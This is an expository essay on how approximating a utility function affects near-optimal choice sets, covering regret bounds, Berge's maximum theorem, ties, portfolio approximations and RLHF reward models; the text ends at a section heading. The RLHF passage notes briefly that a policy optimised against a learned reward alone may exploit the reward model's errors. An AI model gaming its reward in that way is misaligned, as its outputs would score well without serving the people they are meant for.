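# Whether approximating a utility function preserves the near-optimal set of choices

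## The question and the terms it needs

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Economics, decision theory and much of computer science describe a good choice as one that maximises this function. In practice, people usually maximise an approximation of the function they care about. For example, an economist estimates a household's utility from a few dozen purchases, an engineer replaces an intractable objective with one a computer can handle, and an AI company trains a neural network to predict which answers people prefer. Here, u denotes the true utility and û the approximation used in its place.

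A small error in the estimated utilities can lead to a very different choice. Maximisation selects whichever option has the highest utility, so when two options almost tie, a difference of a hundredth can decide between them. Whether that matters depends on what the decision-maker wanted from the choice.

### Five sites for a clinic

Suppose a health authority must build a clinic at one of five sites along a road. It does not know the true utilities, but it has survey scores û that are off by at most 0.3 at every site.

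| Site | Position on the road | True utility u | Possible score û |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | km 10 | 10 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| B | km 90 | 9.8 | 9.5 to 10.1 |
| C | km 12 | 9 | 8.7 to 9.3 |
| D | km 40 | 6 | 5.7 to 6.3 |
| E | km 60 | 2 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

If the survey gives A 9.8 and B 10, the authority builds at B. With errors this small, only B can replace A as the winner, because A scores at least 9.7 and C at most 9.3, and D and E are even further behind.

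Replacing u with û has little effect on the value of the choice, but it can move the chosen site by 80 km, the distance from A to B. The authority loses at most 0.2 in utility. In general, an exact maximiser of û never loses more than twice the largest error, which would be 0.6 here. Completeness also matters if the authority wants a shortlist rather than a single winner. Suppose the shortlist holds every site within 0.5 of the top score. Under u, it contains A and B. If the survey gives A 10.3 and B 9.5, B drops off despite being a good site under u. Errors can also add a site. If the survey gives A, B and C scores of 9.7, 9.5 and 9.3, the shortlist includes C, whose true utility is one point below the best.

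The question of value is whether the options chosen with û are still good under u. The question of location is whether they lie close to the options that would be chosen with u, and the question of completeness is whether every option that was good under u is still among those selected. These questions can have different answers, and which ones matter depends on how the selection will be used. An authority that just wants one good clinic doesn't need its site to be close to those that would be chosen with u. Location does matter if the authority has already bought land near km 10, and completeness matters if it plans to pass the shortlist to a second committee with different criteria.

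### Best sets, near-optimal sets and regret

Let X be the set of options. The best set (argmax) of a utility function u contains every option that maximises u over X. It can have many members, and Royset (2020) remarks in *Set-Convergence and Its Application* that solution sets in optimisation are rarely single points. The near-optimal set with slack ε contains every option x with u(x) ≥ max u − ε, so it equals the best set when ε = 0. For the clinic, the best set is {A}, a slack of 0.5 gives {A, B}, and a slack of 1 gives {A, B, C}.

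The regret of choosing an option x is the true utility given up, max u − u(x). Building at B has a regret of 0.2. The uniform error δ is the largest gap between û(x) and u(x) over all options, so the survey guarantees δ ≤ 0.3.

A choice correspondence is a rule that outputs a set of acceptable options, so it can include ties. Economists usually let the menu vary. Dziewulski (2021), for example, in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, defines it as a mapping from each menu to the options an agent would consider choosing from it. In the approximation problem, the menu X stays fixed while the utility function changes from u to û, and the choice correspondence maps each utility function to its best set or its near-optimal set. Location and completeness then become two kinds of continuity of this mapping, upper and lower hemicontinuity respectively.

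The fixed menu is a real restriction, because a small error in the constraints can greatly change the best choice. One of Royset's examples, turned from minimisation into maximisation, is to find the largest x that satisfies x³ − x² − x + 1 ≤ 0. The constraint holds for every x up to −1 and at the isolated point x = 1, so the answer is 1. If we add 0.01 to the left-hand side, x = 1 no longer qualifies and the answer falls to just below −1. The objective is still exact and the constraint is off by only 0.01 everywhere, but the maximum value and its location are both badly wrong. We can fold the constraint into the utility by giving forbidden options a utility of minus infinity, but then the same error makes û(1) minus infinity instead of 1, so δ is infinite.

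A positive slack also helps when a utility function has no maximum. For example, if x can be any number above zero and u(x) = −x, a smaller x is always better, so no choice is best. If zero is also allowed, the best set is {0}. Royset (2019), in *Stability and Error Analysis for Optimization and Generalized Equations*, uses this pair of problems (again as minimisation) to show that the distance between two problems can be zero while one has a solution and the other has none. But if "max u" means the least upper bound, then for any slack ε > 0 both near-optimal sets contain every number above 0 up to ε, and they differ only in whether they include 0.

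ε and δ are meaningless without a unit, because doubling every utility doubles both without changing the ranking. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) therefore expresses slack as a fraction of the utility gap between a best and a worst option. That gap is 8 for the clinic, so a slack of 0.5 is one sixteenth of it. If u ranks gambles by their expected utility, this fraction can also be interpreted by comparing two gambles. The first yields B with probability 16/17 and the best site, A, with probability 1/17. The second yields A with probability 16/17 and the worst site, E, with probability 1/17. B belongs to the near-optimal set if the first gamble is at least as good as the second, and it is, with an expected utility of about 9.81 against 9.53. With C in place of B, the first gamble's expected utility is only 9.06, so C is not in the set.

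### How far apart two sets are

Assessing location and completeness requires a measure of how far apart sets of options are. The distance from a point to a set is the distance to the set's nearest point. Royset defines the excess of a set C over a set D as the greatest distance from a point of C to D. (Strictly, it is the least upper bound of these distances, and it is infinite if D is empty and C is not.) Excess is one-sided, so the excess of C over D can differ from the excess of D over C. The Hausdorff distance between the sets is the larger of the two.

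Suppose the near-optimal set is [0, 2] under u and [1, 5] under û. The point of the new set farthest from the old one is 5, which is 3 away from 2, so the excess of the new set over the old is 3. The point of the old set farthest from the new one is 0, which is 1 away from 1, so the excess of the old set over the new is 1. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two, 3. The excess of the new set over the old measures how badly location fails, and the excess of the old over the new measures how badly completeness fails. If û had selected only [0, 1], every selected point would be near-optimal under u, so the first excess would be 0, but half of the old set would be missing, and the second excess would be 1.

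The clinic's shortlists show the same asymmetry. {A} has an excess of 0 over {A, B}, but {A, B} has an excess of 80 km over {A}. Distance by road is also a poor guide to difference in utility: C has five times the regret of B, but {A, B, C} has an excess of only 2 km over {A, B} because C is next to A.

All of this requires choosing a distance between options. For portfolios the choice is easy, because we can use the share of money that must be moved to turn one portfolio into another. A fund that holds 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds is 5 per cent away from a 55/45 split, and this distance matters in practice because moving money incurs fees. Texts have no such obvious distance. Counting edits would rate a prescription that changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" as closer to the original than a faithful paraphrase, since the dangerous change inserts one character and the paraphrase may alter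 nearly every word. A measure of meaning would do better, but someone would have to build it, and it would probably be a learned approximation with its own errors. The crudest distance is 0 for identical options and 1 for any others. With that distance, comparing location only means checking whether û selects options that u would have selected.

Royset proves most of his results for general metric spaces, so they hold for any distance but give no basis for choosing one. Comparing options by value avoids that choice, because regret is a difference in utility and requires no distance between options. When the options are texts, asking about value is usually more natural than asking about distance.

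### Choosers who stop at good enough

Near-optimal sets also describe how people choose. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) observed that people cannot perfectly discriminate between utilities, and built a theory in which a difference counts only if it is noticeable. Indifference is then no longer transitive. For example, if the authority notices only utility differences above 0.9, it cannot tell A from B (a gap of 0.2) or B from C (0.8), but it can tell A from C (1.0).

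Dziewulski turns this idea into a model of approximate utility maximisation. A chooser may take x from a menu only if u(x) + ε(y) ≥ u(y) for every option y on that menu, where the threshold ε(y) may depend on the option passed over. (He writes δ for the threshold, but this δ is unrelated to the uniform error.) If the threshold is the same for all options, the acceptable choices are exactly the near-optimal set with slack ε. To test the model, say that a person reveals a strict preference for x over y by taking x when something objectively better than y was on offer. *A revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (Dziewulski, 2025), the published version, shows that a person's choices fit the model if and only if these strict preferences contain no cycles.

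People may stop short of the maximum because their perception is limited or because switching to something slightly better takes mental or physical effort. Some of the shortfall also seems to come from people failing to follow principles they accept. Dziewulski cites an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which 90 per cent of subjects said they wanted to follow the rule of first-order stochastic dominance (never take a gamble when another makes higher rewards more likely), and 85 per cent of those then broke it at least once.

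The economist Herbert Simon's older idea of satisficing, taking anything that meets some standard, is looser than the threshold model. It requires only that if x is acceptable on a menu, so is anything on that menu at least as good as x, and the standard may change from menu to menu. Dziewulski gives a case with four options a, b, c and d, where b is objectively better than a, and d is objectively better than c. A person never takes a when b is available or c when d is available, but takes a from the menu {a, d} and c from {b, c}. Under the threshold model, taking a when d is available implies u(a) ≥ u(d) − ε(d), and never taking c when d is available implies u(d) − ε(d) > u(c). So u(a) > u(c). The same reasoning applied to the menu {b, c} gives u(c) > u(a), a contradiction. A satisficer whose standard drops on the menu {b, c} can make both choices. Data on ordinary consumer purchases from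 a budget cannot distinguish the two models.

The chooser in Dziewulski's model has the right utility function, u, but stops before maximising it, whereas an authority that maximises û has the wrong function. Both can still end up in the near-optimal set of u. In either case we can judge the result by u, which Dziewulski keeps as the measure of welfare even when choices depart from it. Many real decisions combine the two, because people score options roughly and stop searching when they find one that is good enough.

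### Reward models and policies

In AI, a common approximate utility is the reward model, a function trained on human or machine judgements to score an AI system's outputs. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that developers cannot access the true reward, u, so they use a model fitted to preference data as a proxy, û. Annotators usually provide these data by comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard recipe, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In that model, an annotator prefers a response with score û₁ to one with score û₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(û₁ − û₂)), and training adjusts û to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. A lead of 0.2 corresponds to a preference probability of 55 per cent, and a lead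 of 1 to 73 per cent. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so the comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and someone has to fix it before a uniform error between û and u is well defined. The trained model can score any text, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out. That includes texts unlike any the annotators compared, but the training loss averages only over the pairs they did compare, so it does not bound δ.

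A policy is a rule, possibly random, for what a system does in each situation. A language model's policy π gives a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Optimising a policy against a reward model means adjusting those probabilities, with û held fixed, so that the responses score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start from a model already trained on human demonstrations, keep a frozen copy as the reference policy π_ref, and maximise E[û(x, y)] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The expectation E is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts probability towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The temperature τ, a symbol *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) also uses, sets the strength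 of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies this penalty on the grounds that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. With τ = 0 and no other limit on the search, an optimal policy puts all its probability on the best set of û, wherever that set lies among all possible texts.

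## How much value is lost when the error is bounded everywhere

If û is within δ of u on every option, choosing an exact maximiser of û loses at most 2δ of true utility. This bound doesn't depend on the number of options or require a defined distance between them. It holds even though the clinic's survey can move the chosen site by 80 km, and an optimal policy for û can put its probability anywhere among all possible texts.

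### Two inclusions and their proof

Write N(u, ε) for the near-optimal set of u with slack ε, and suppose that |û(x) − u(x)| ≤ δ for every option x. Then

N(u, ε − 2δ) ⊆ N(û, ε) ⊆ N(u, ε + 2δ).

The right-hand inclusion bounds the value lost by using û, since every option within ε of the best under û is within ε + 2δ of the best under u. The left-hand inclusion means that every option within ε − 2δ of the best under u is also within ε of the best under û, so the approximation doesn't exclude any of these options.

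To prove the right-hand inclusion, take an option x in N(û, ε) and compare it with any option y.

- u(y) ≤ û(y) + δ, because û understates y by at most δ.
- û(y) ≤ û(x) + ε, because x is within ε of the best under û.
- û(x) ≤ u(x) + δ, because û overstates x by at most δ.

Together these give u(y) ≤ u(x) + ε + 2δ. This holds for every y, so the least upper bound of u is also at most u(x) + ε + 2δ, which means x belongs to N(u, ε + 2δ). The argument works even if neither function has a maximum.

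The assumption is symmetric in u and û, so swapping them shows that every option in N(u, ε′) belongs to N(û, ε′ + 2δ). Setting ε′ = ε − 2δ gives the left-hand inclusion. If ε is smaller than 2δ, the left-hand set is empty and the inclusion holds trivially.

For the clinic, 2δ is 0.6. If the health authority wants a shortlist that is certain to include every site within 0.2 of the best, it should keep every site within 0.8 of the top survey score. B then stays on the list even in the worst case, when the survey gives A 10.3 and B 9.5. The list may also include sites up to 1.4 below the best, so it could include C (1 below) but never D (4 below).

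An example with two options shows that the 2δ bound cannot be improved. Let u(a) = 2δ and u(b) = 0, and let û understate a by δ and overstate b by δ. Both options then score δ under û, so a maximiser of û may pick b and lose 2δ. Breaking the tie in favour of a would avoid this loss, but if we lower u(a) by any small η > 0, b scores higher under û and the loss is 2δ − η. The left-hand inclusion is also tight. Keep u(b) = 0, let u(a) = ε − 2δ + η, and let û overstate a by δ and understate b by δ. Option b is then only ε − 2δ + η below the best option under u, but it is ε + η below under û, so it is not ε-optimal under û.

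The loss reaches the bound only if the approximation overestimates the chosen option and underestimates the best one, both by the maximum error. There must also be an option whose regret equals the bound. The clinic has no site with a regret between 0.2 and 1, so it can lose at most 0.2, a third of the bound.

### Constants and units

Adding 5 to every survey score changes no difference between scores, so every near-optimal set stays the same. It can still raise δ by 5. What counts is the spread of the error, its maximum minus its minimum. Write e(x) = û(x) − u(x) for the error and s for its spread. For any two options,

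u(y) − u(x) = [û(y) − û(x)] + [e(x) − e(y)],

and the second bracket is never more than s. So s can replace 2δ in both inclusions. It is never larger than 2δ, and it can be far smaller. Suppose the survey overstates every site by between 4 and 4.2. Then 2δ is 8.4, more than the whole gap of 8 between the best site and the worst, and the bound is useless. The spread is 0.2, so the authority loses at most 0.2. Subtracting 4.1 from every score would bring δ down to 0.1, half the spread, and no other constant does better.

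Bradley–Terry comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, but this is harmless for the same reason. A language model chooses among responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

Changing the unit of utility rescales δ, so the size of the bound can be judged only against a scale, such as the range of u over the menu. For the five sites, the bound 2δ is 0.6, or 7.5 per cent of the range. If the menu held only A and B, the same bound would rule out neither, because their utilities differ by only 0.2.

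A choice can also be good when the error is large. If û = 2u, the error equals u and has a spread of 8 for the clinic, yet û ranks every site correctly. An analyst who suspects a mismatch of units can look for the positive multiple of û whose error has the smallest spread, and rescale the slack to match. Exact maximisation doesn't require this rescaling, because any strictly increasing transformation of u has the same best set.

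### When the best option keeps its place

With finitely many options, a small enough error leaves the winner unchanged. Let x* be the best option under u, and let its lead be the gap in true utility between it and the runner-up. For any other option y,

û(x*) − û(y) ≥ [u(x*) − δ] − [u(y) + δ] ≥ lead − 2δ.

So if x* leads the runner-up by more than 2δ, it is also the only best option under û. If it leads by less, some error within the bound puts the runner-up on top. A leads B by only 0.2, so the survey can rank B above A. Without B on the menu, A would lead C by 1 and win in every possible survey.

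The same argument applies to groups of options. B is ahead of C by 0.8, which is more than 0.6, so the two highest-scoring sites are always A and B, in some order. A near-optimal set with slack ε stays the same if no option has a regret above ε − 2δ and up to ε + 2δ, because then the two outer sets in the inclusions coincide. For the clinic, a slack of 2 meets this condition, so the shortlist is {A, B, C} whatever the survey results. With a slack of 0.5 the condition fails, and B could drop off the shortlist or C could join it.

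The best option's lead over the second-best usually shrinks as the number of options grows, because more options fall within the same range of utilities. Suppose n options have utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10. The n values divide the range into n + 1 pieces of equal expected length, and the lead is one of these pieces, so its expected size is 10/(n + 1). The probability that the lead exceeds 0.6 is 0.94ⁿ, which is 73 per cent for 5 options and less than 5 per cent for 50.

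Whether the lead shrinks as options are added depends on how often very good options turn up. If utilities follow an exponential distribution, the expected lead is the same for any number of options, and with heavier tails it grows. But if the options form a continuum on which u is continuous, options near the best one have utilities arbitrarily close to the maximum, so the lead is zero. Texts come close to this case because most good answers have a paraphrase that is about as good. The lead condition then gives no guarantee, but the 2δ bound on value still holds.

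### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain probabilities

Suppose each option is a gamble over outcomes, and û is within δ of u on every outcome. A gamble's expected error is an average of errors between −δ and δ, so it also lies between −δ and δ. Both inclusions therefore hold for gambles ranked by expected utility, provided the decision-maker has the right probabilities. This includes a single choice by a policy that picks its responses at random, but errors can accumulate over many steps.

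Troffaes (2012), in *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice*, allows errors in the probabilities as well. His decision-maker faces an unknown state of the world, and each option yields a utility that depends on the state. (He works with losses, which are these utilities with the sign reversed.) To make the problem small enough for a computer, he divides the states into finitely many cells and makes two approximations:

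- One number per cell replaces the utilities of an option in that cell. It may be off by at most a fraction α of the option's range, the gap between its highest and lowest utility over all states.
- One probability per cell replaces the original distribution. The absolute differences, summed over the cells, come to at most β.

Troffaes writes ε and δ for α and β, and he expresses slack as a fraction of the largest range of any option. If an option is within a slack c of the best in the approximate problem, he proves that it is within

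c(1 + 2α) + 2α + 2β(1 + 2α)

of the best in the original problem. To first order, the slack grows by 2(α + β). With α = 0.01, β = 0.02 and c = 0, the exact bound is 6.08 per cent of the range and the first-order version is 6 per cent. Going from the original problem to the approximate one also adds about 2(α + β). Troffaes therefore recommends solving the approximate problem with a slack of 2(α + β). That keeps every option that was originally optimal and admits none that falls short by more than about 4(α + β), which is the clinic's widened shortlist again.

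The probability term in Troffaes's proof is larger than it needs to be. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the total probability that some cells gain equals the total that the others lose, and this is at most β/2. Moving that much probability changes an expected utility by at most β/2 of the range, while the proof allows β. With the smaller term, the slack grows by about 2α + β.

The theorem assumes a single utility function with a finite range and requires α to be below one half. It does not cover a menu like the clinic's, because it measures errors relative to each option's range of utility over states. Each of the clinic's sites has the same utility in every state, so the range is zero and no error is permitted.

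In other respects the theorem is more general than the simple bound. The decision-maker may hold a whole set of probability distributions and accept any option that is best under at least one of them. The set can have any shape, as long as each distribution in it has a close counterpart in the approximating set and vice versa. However, for four options and α = 0.1, the guarantee may require up to 14,641 cells, and even with only 16 cells and β = 0.1 the bound on the number of distributions is about 10²¹. Troffaes calls this result "quite depressing", but he stresses that only extreme problems reach these limits. The number of distributions needed can also fall sharply if an option only has to do at least as well as each rival under some distribution, which may differ from rival to rival. It is then enough to approximate the extreme points of the set of distributions (more precisely, of its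 closed convex hull), and the first-order bound stays the same.

### Mean and variance in place of expected utility

Investors have long used an approximate utility that economists can check against the real one. In expected utility theory, an investor should choose the portfolio that maximises the expected utility of final wealth, which depends on the whole distribution of returns. Under Markowitz's mean–variance method, introduced in the 1950s, the investor considers only the mean and variance of each portfolio's return. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, observe that most of economics and statistics uses expected utility, while financial economics commonly uses mean–variance.

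Suppose an investor's utility is the logarithm of wealth. For a return r on one unit of wealth, the second-order Taylor approximation of log(1 + r) is r − r²/2, and its expected value depends only on the mean and variance of r. The error, the quadratic minus the logarithm, falls steadily as r rises, so its spread is its value at the lowest return minus its value at the highest. If every available portfolio returns between −10 and +10 per cent a month, the spread is 0.00067, and choosing with the quadratic costs the investor at most the equivalent of $67 a month on $100,000. For returns between −50 and +50 per cent, the spread is 0.099, almost 150 times as large. If a portfolio can lose everything, the spread is infinite.

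This is a worst case, and studies on market data have generally found much smaller losses. In 1979, Levy and Markowitz showed that an investor who knew only means and variances would typically do very well for various utility functions and historical return distributions. Their investor chose from a finite list of distributions, so Kroll, Levy and Markowitz (1984), in *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization*, extended the question to the infinitely many portfolios an investor can form under standard constraints. They found the portfolio with the highest average utility over historical returns and compared it with one from a dense grid of mean–variance efficient portfolios. *The opportunity cost of mean–variance choice under estimation risk* later followed the same method.

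To give the comparison a unit, Kroll and his co-authors measured utility as a gain over a naive portfolio. The shortfall is the percentage of the best attainable gain that the approximate rule misses.

Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, applied this measure to 1,196 months of American data, from July 1926 to February 2026. He used utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, where a coefficient of 1 means logarithmic utility and 5 means a very cautious investor. His approximate rule uses only means, variances and covariances. The exact optimum uses the full record of returns, and the naive portfolio splits the same total risky investment equally among the assets. For stocks and long-term government bonds, he reports these holdings, as multiples of initial wealth, and shortfalls:

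| Risk aversion | Approximate rule (stocks, bonds) | Exact optimum (stocks, bonds) | Reported shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.19, 4.79 | 2.83, 4.87 | 4.86% |
| 2 | 1.59, 2.40 | 1.56, 2.46 | 0.58% |
| 3 | 1.06, 1.60 | 1.07, 1.63 | 0.22% |
| 5 | 0.64, 0.96 | 0.66, 0.97 | 1.45% |

The first shortfall doesn't match the expected utilities printed next to it, which are 0.013409 for the approximate rule, 0.013665 for the exact optimum and 0.010897 for the naive portfolio. These utilities give a shortfall of 9.2 per cent, so at least one of the four printed numbers must be wrong. Whether Whelan's main claim holds, that the rule captures at least 95 per cent of the attainable gain, depends on which number is wrong. The shortfalls in the other rows match their utilities up to rounding. So do those for a second dataset of ten industry portfolios, which are 2.46 per cent at a risk aversion of 2,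 1.28 per cent at 3 and 0.87 per cent at 5.

Portfolio composition seems to change more than utility does, although the percentages measure different things. At a risk aversion of 1, the approximate rule holds 13 per cent more stocks than the exact optimum. Whelan also compares the rule with a more accurate approximation that includes skewness and kurtosis. For the ten industries at the same risk aversion, this approximation gives a portfolio almost proportional to the rule's overall, but the share of utility companies falls from 2.3 to 0.9 per cent and the share of shops from 2.6 to 1.1 per cent. By contrast, *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility*, which also used historical returns, found that the two optimal portfolios were "virtually identical" in many cases.

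Holdings can change more than value does when the utility function is smooth. Such a function is almost flat near an interior maximum, so the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best choice. If u(x) = 2x − x², the best choice is x = 1, and missing it by 10 per cent lowers utility by 1 per cent.

*Mean-Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1985), a comment in the *Journal of Finance*, accepted that Kroll and his co-authors had dealt with constants added to or multiplying the utility function, but called their ratio of expected utilities arbitrary. This objection certainly applies to the choice of naive portfolio, because a worse one enlarges the attainable gain and makes every shortfall look smaller. Certainty equivalents avoid the problem. A portfolio's certainty equivalent is the sure amount of wealth with the same utility, so it is the same for all utility functions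 that rank gambles identically. By this measure, the shortfall of 2.46 per cent in Whelan's industry data is worth about $11 a month on $100,000.

Whelan's exact optimum also relies on a century of returns that no investor could have known in advance. *The opportunity cost of mean–variance choice under estimation risk* tested portfolios on returns outside the sample used to choose them, and found that direct utility maximisation was likely to do worse than the mean–variance alternative. The disadvantage was greater where direct maximisation had looked much better in the original sample. This is probably because average utility over past returns only approximates expected utility, and maximising it exactly also fits the portfolio to chance patterns in the sample.

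Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, reviewed half a century of such studies and judged them generally supportive, with caveats. He argued that the method requires neither normally distributed returns nor quadratic utility, only that a careful choice among efficient portfolios comes close to maximising expected utility for many risk-averse investors. Whether this condition holds depends on the available options as well as the formula. Suppose an investor scores gambles by their mean minus 0.05 times their variance, and is offered a free ticket that pays $100 with a probability of 1 per cent. The mean is 1 and the variance is 99, so the ticket scores −3.95 and the investor turns it down, although it cannot lose money.

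Whelan's data contain a worse failure, for the ten industries at a risk aversion of 1. The approximate rule borrows so heavily that its risky investments exceed four times initial wealth, which in some historical months would have left the investor with negative wealth. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no quadratic stays within a finite δ of it there. Whelan leaves this case out of his shortfall figures because the utility is undefined.

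## What happens to the set of best choices

As the uniform error δ shrinks to zero, so does the true utility lost by maximising û. When the conditions of Claude Berge's maximum theorem (1959) hold, options far from the true best ones also eventually stop being best under û. But options that are best under u can fail to be best under û however small δ becomes.

### Berge's maximum theorem

Let B(u) be the best set of u, and let û₁, û₂, … be approximations of u whose uniform errors δ₁, δ₂, … tend to zero. In the simplest version of the theorem, the menu X is fixed and compact, and u and every ûₙ are continuous. Compactness means that every sequence of options has a subsequence that converges to an option on the menu. Every finite menu is compact, and so is [0, 1], but [0, ∞) is not, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges.

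The theorem has two conclusions. The maximum value is continuous, so max ûₙ tends to max u. The best set is non-empty, compact and upper hemicontinuous, which means that for any distance r > 0, every option in B(ûₙ) lies within r of B(u) once δₙ is small enough. In other words, the excess of B(ûₙ) over B(u) tends to zero. Lower hemicontinuity would require the other excess to vanish too, so that every option in B(u) eventually has a member of B(ûₙ) within r of it. The theorem doesn't promise this. (Many mathematicians write "semicontinuous" for both properties.)

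To prove upper hemicontinuity, take a best option xₙ under each ûₙ and suppose first that these options converge to some x. For any rival y,

ûₙ(xₙ) ≥ ûₙ(y).

The right-hand side tends to u(y). The left-hand side tends to u(x), because

|ûₙ(xₙ) − u(x)| ≤ |ûₙ(xₙ) − u(xₙ)| + |u(xₙ) − u(x)|,

where the first term is at most δₙ and the second vanishes because u is continuous. So u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y, and x is a best option under u. Mathematicians call this property a closed graph.

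Suppose upper hemicontinuity failed. Then for some r > 0 there would be infinitely many n with a best option xₙ more than r away from B(u). By compactness, a subsequence of these options would converge to an x that is at least r away from B(u). But x is in B(u) because the graph is closed, which is a contradiction.

The 2δ bound on regret gives a threshold for how small the error must be, which the proof leaves unspecified. Let g(r) be the regret of the best option at distance r or more from B(u). A maximiser of û has regret at most 2δ, so if 2δ < g(r), it must lie closer than r to B(u). For the clinic, B is the only site at least 80 km from A, and its regret is 0.2, so the survey's error would have to be below 0.1 to rule B out. That error can be as large as 0.3.

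The theorem also covers a feasible set that changes along with the utility. *On topological properties of Argmin multifunction* (Holá and Čapka, 2025) proves this version directly, for minimisation. When distances between options are defined, the result requires non-empty compact feasible sets Kₙ whose Hausdorff distance from the true set K tends to zero. A small excess of Kₙ over K ensures that the limit x is feasible. A rival y in K may be missing from Kₙ, so the proof compares xₙ with a point yₙ in Kₙ that is close to y, which exists because the excess of K over Kₙ is small. Royset's cubic constraint does not keep this second excess small, because its small error leaves no feasible point near x = 1.

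### Best options that vanish

Let u(x) = 0 for every x in [0, 1], and let ûₙ(x) = x/n. The uniform error is 1/n, which tends to zero. Under u every option is best, so B(u) = [0, 1]. Under ûₙ only x = 1 is best, for every n. The excess of {1} over [0, 1] is 0, as Berge's theorem requires, but the excess of [0, 1] over {1} is 1, because the option 0 is at distance 1 from the option 1. The Hausdorff distance between the two best sets is therefore 1 for every n.

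The approximation loses no true utility, because every option in [0, 1] has utility 0. It fails only on completeness, meaning that it misses some of the best options. A near-optimal set with any fixed slack would include all of [0, 1] once 1/n was no larger than the slack.

The approximation −x/n is as accurate as x/n but selects x = 0. Two analysts with errors of one in a million could therefore recommend opposite ends of the menu, and both would be right about the value of their choice to within that error. Similarly, a tiny change in the reward function can completely change the optimal policy.

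### When the best option is unique

If u has only one best option x*, its best set can't lose members in this way. For any r > 0, every member of B(û) is within r of x* when the error is small enough. Since B(û) is never empty, at least one member of B(û) is then within r of x*. Both excesses are therefore at most r, so the best set changes continuously at u.

Uniqueness is also necessary if û can be any continuous function close to u. Suppose x and y are both best under u, and subtract a small multiple η of the distance from x:

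û(z) = u(z) − η·d(x, z).

Now x is the only best option, because it keeps its full utility and every other option loses some. The error is at most η times the width of the menu, so we can make it as small as we like, but y is no longer a best option. If we had measured the distance from y instead, we would have kept y and lost x.

Gaumont, Kamburova and Revalski (2026), in *Generic variational principles for supinf problems with constraints*, prove a similar result for a leader who maximises the payoff that remains after a follower's most damaging reply. Under continuity and compactness conditions, an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can bring all solutions close to any given original solution. The new solutions stay close to it if any further change in the payoffs is small enough. Ordinary maximisation is the special case in which the follower has only one reply.

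### How common ties are

Ties for the best option are rare in several precise senses. *Most of the Optimization Problems have Unique Solution* (Kenderov, 1984) gave one of the founding results, that on a compact menu with a distance, most continuous utility functions have a single best option. "Most" is meant in René Baire's technical sense, and the tools above are enough to show why this is true. For each whole number k, consider the utility functions whose best set is less than 1/k wide.

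- These functions form an open set: by upper hemicontinuity, a small enough change keeps the best set narrower than 1/k.
- They are also dense, meaning that every utility function has one of them arbitrarily close to it, because subtracting η·d(x, z) leaves a single best option.

A function that meets the condition for every k has exactly one best option. A property holds for most functions, in Baire's sense, if countably many open and dense conditions like these guarantee it. Showing that the best set typically varies continuously does not require proving uniqueness. *Ergodic Optimization with Linear Constraints* (2026) states a theorem that any upper hemicontinuous correspondence with non-empty compact values in a metric space is fully continuous at most points in Baire's sense.

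However, a set of numbers can contain "most" numbers in Baire's sense and still have length zero, so these results don't establish anything about probability. *Typical Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimization* (2025) gives a probabilistic result for a related problem, in which the options are the probability distributions that a dynamical system leaves unchanged. If the system never moves, every distribution qualifies and the problem reduces to ordinary maximisation. The utility functions with ties then form a Haar null set. This means that some method of drawing a random perturbation produces a tie with probability zero, whatever utility function we add the perturbation to.

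In applied work the randomness usually comes from data. Cox (2018), in *Almost Sure Uniqueness of a Global Minimum Without Convexity*, considers an objective that depends on a random vector with a probability density. Given enough smoothness, the optimum is unique with probability 1 if no two distinct options can tie in a degenerate way. A tie is degenerate if both options pass the first-order test for an optimum and no small change in the data alters the difference between them, to first order. *Almost Every Convex or Quadratic Programming Problem Is Well Posed* gives another result of this kind. Among quadratic programmes of a fixed size that have a feasible point, the ill-posed ones have measure zero. (A problem is well posed, roughly, if it has one solution and this solution is stable.)

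Ties return when the problem is symmetric. One of Cox's applications fits a mixture of normal distributions to data by maximum likelihood. The best fit is unique with probability 1 if the analyst lists the components in order of their means and the number of components is at most the square root of the sample size. Without the ordering, swapping two labels leaves the fit unchanged, so three components with different means give six equally good solutions. More data can't break this tie, because all six have the same likelihood for every sample. An approximation keeps all six if it preserves the symmetry, but otherwise it may keep only one.

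Ties are also hard to avoid across a family of utility functions. Let u(x) = x² − ax on [0, 1], where a is a weight that the analyst must set. The best option is x = 1 when a < 1 and x = 0 when a > 1, and the two tie at a = 1. Moving a from 0.99 to 1.01 changes no utility by more than 0.02, but it moves the best option from 1 to 0. A weight chosen at random would almost never produce the tie, but one that changes gradually from below 1 to above 1 has to pass through it.

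Barbosa, Pellegrino and Raposo (2026), in *(α,β)-lineability and spaceability of functions with a unique maximum*, recall a theorem that Gurariy and Quarta published in 2004. It states that any two linearly independent continuous functions on a closed interval have a nonzero weighted sum with a tie for its maximum. On the surface of a ball, by contrast, every weighted sum of the three coordinates peaks at a single point unless all the weights are zero. Barbosa and colleagues prove that any four linearly independent continuous functions on that surface have a nonzero weighted sum with a tie.

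Uniqueness also doesn't rule out near-ties, such as the one between the clinic's sites A and B. For a fixed error, the size of g(r) matters more than whether u has an exact tie.

### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

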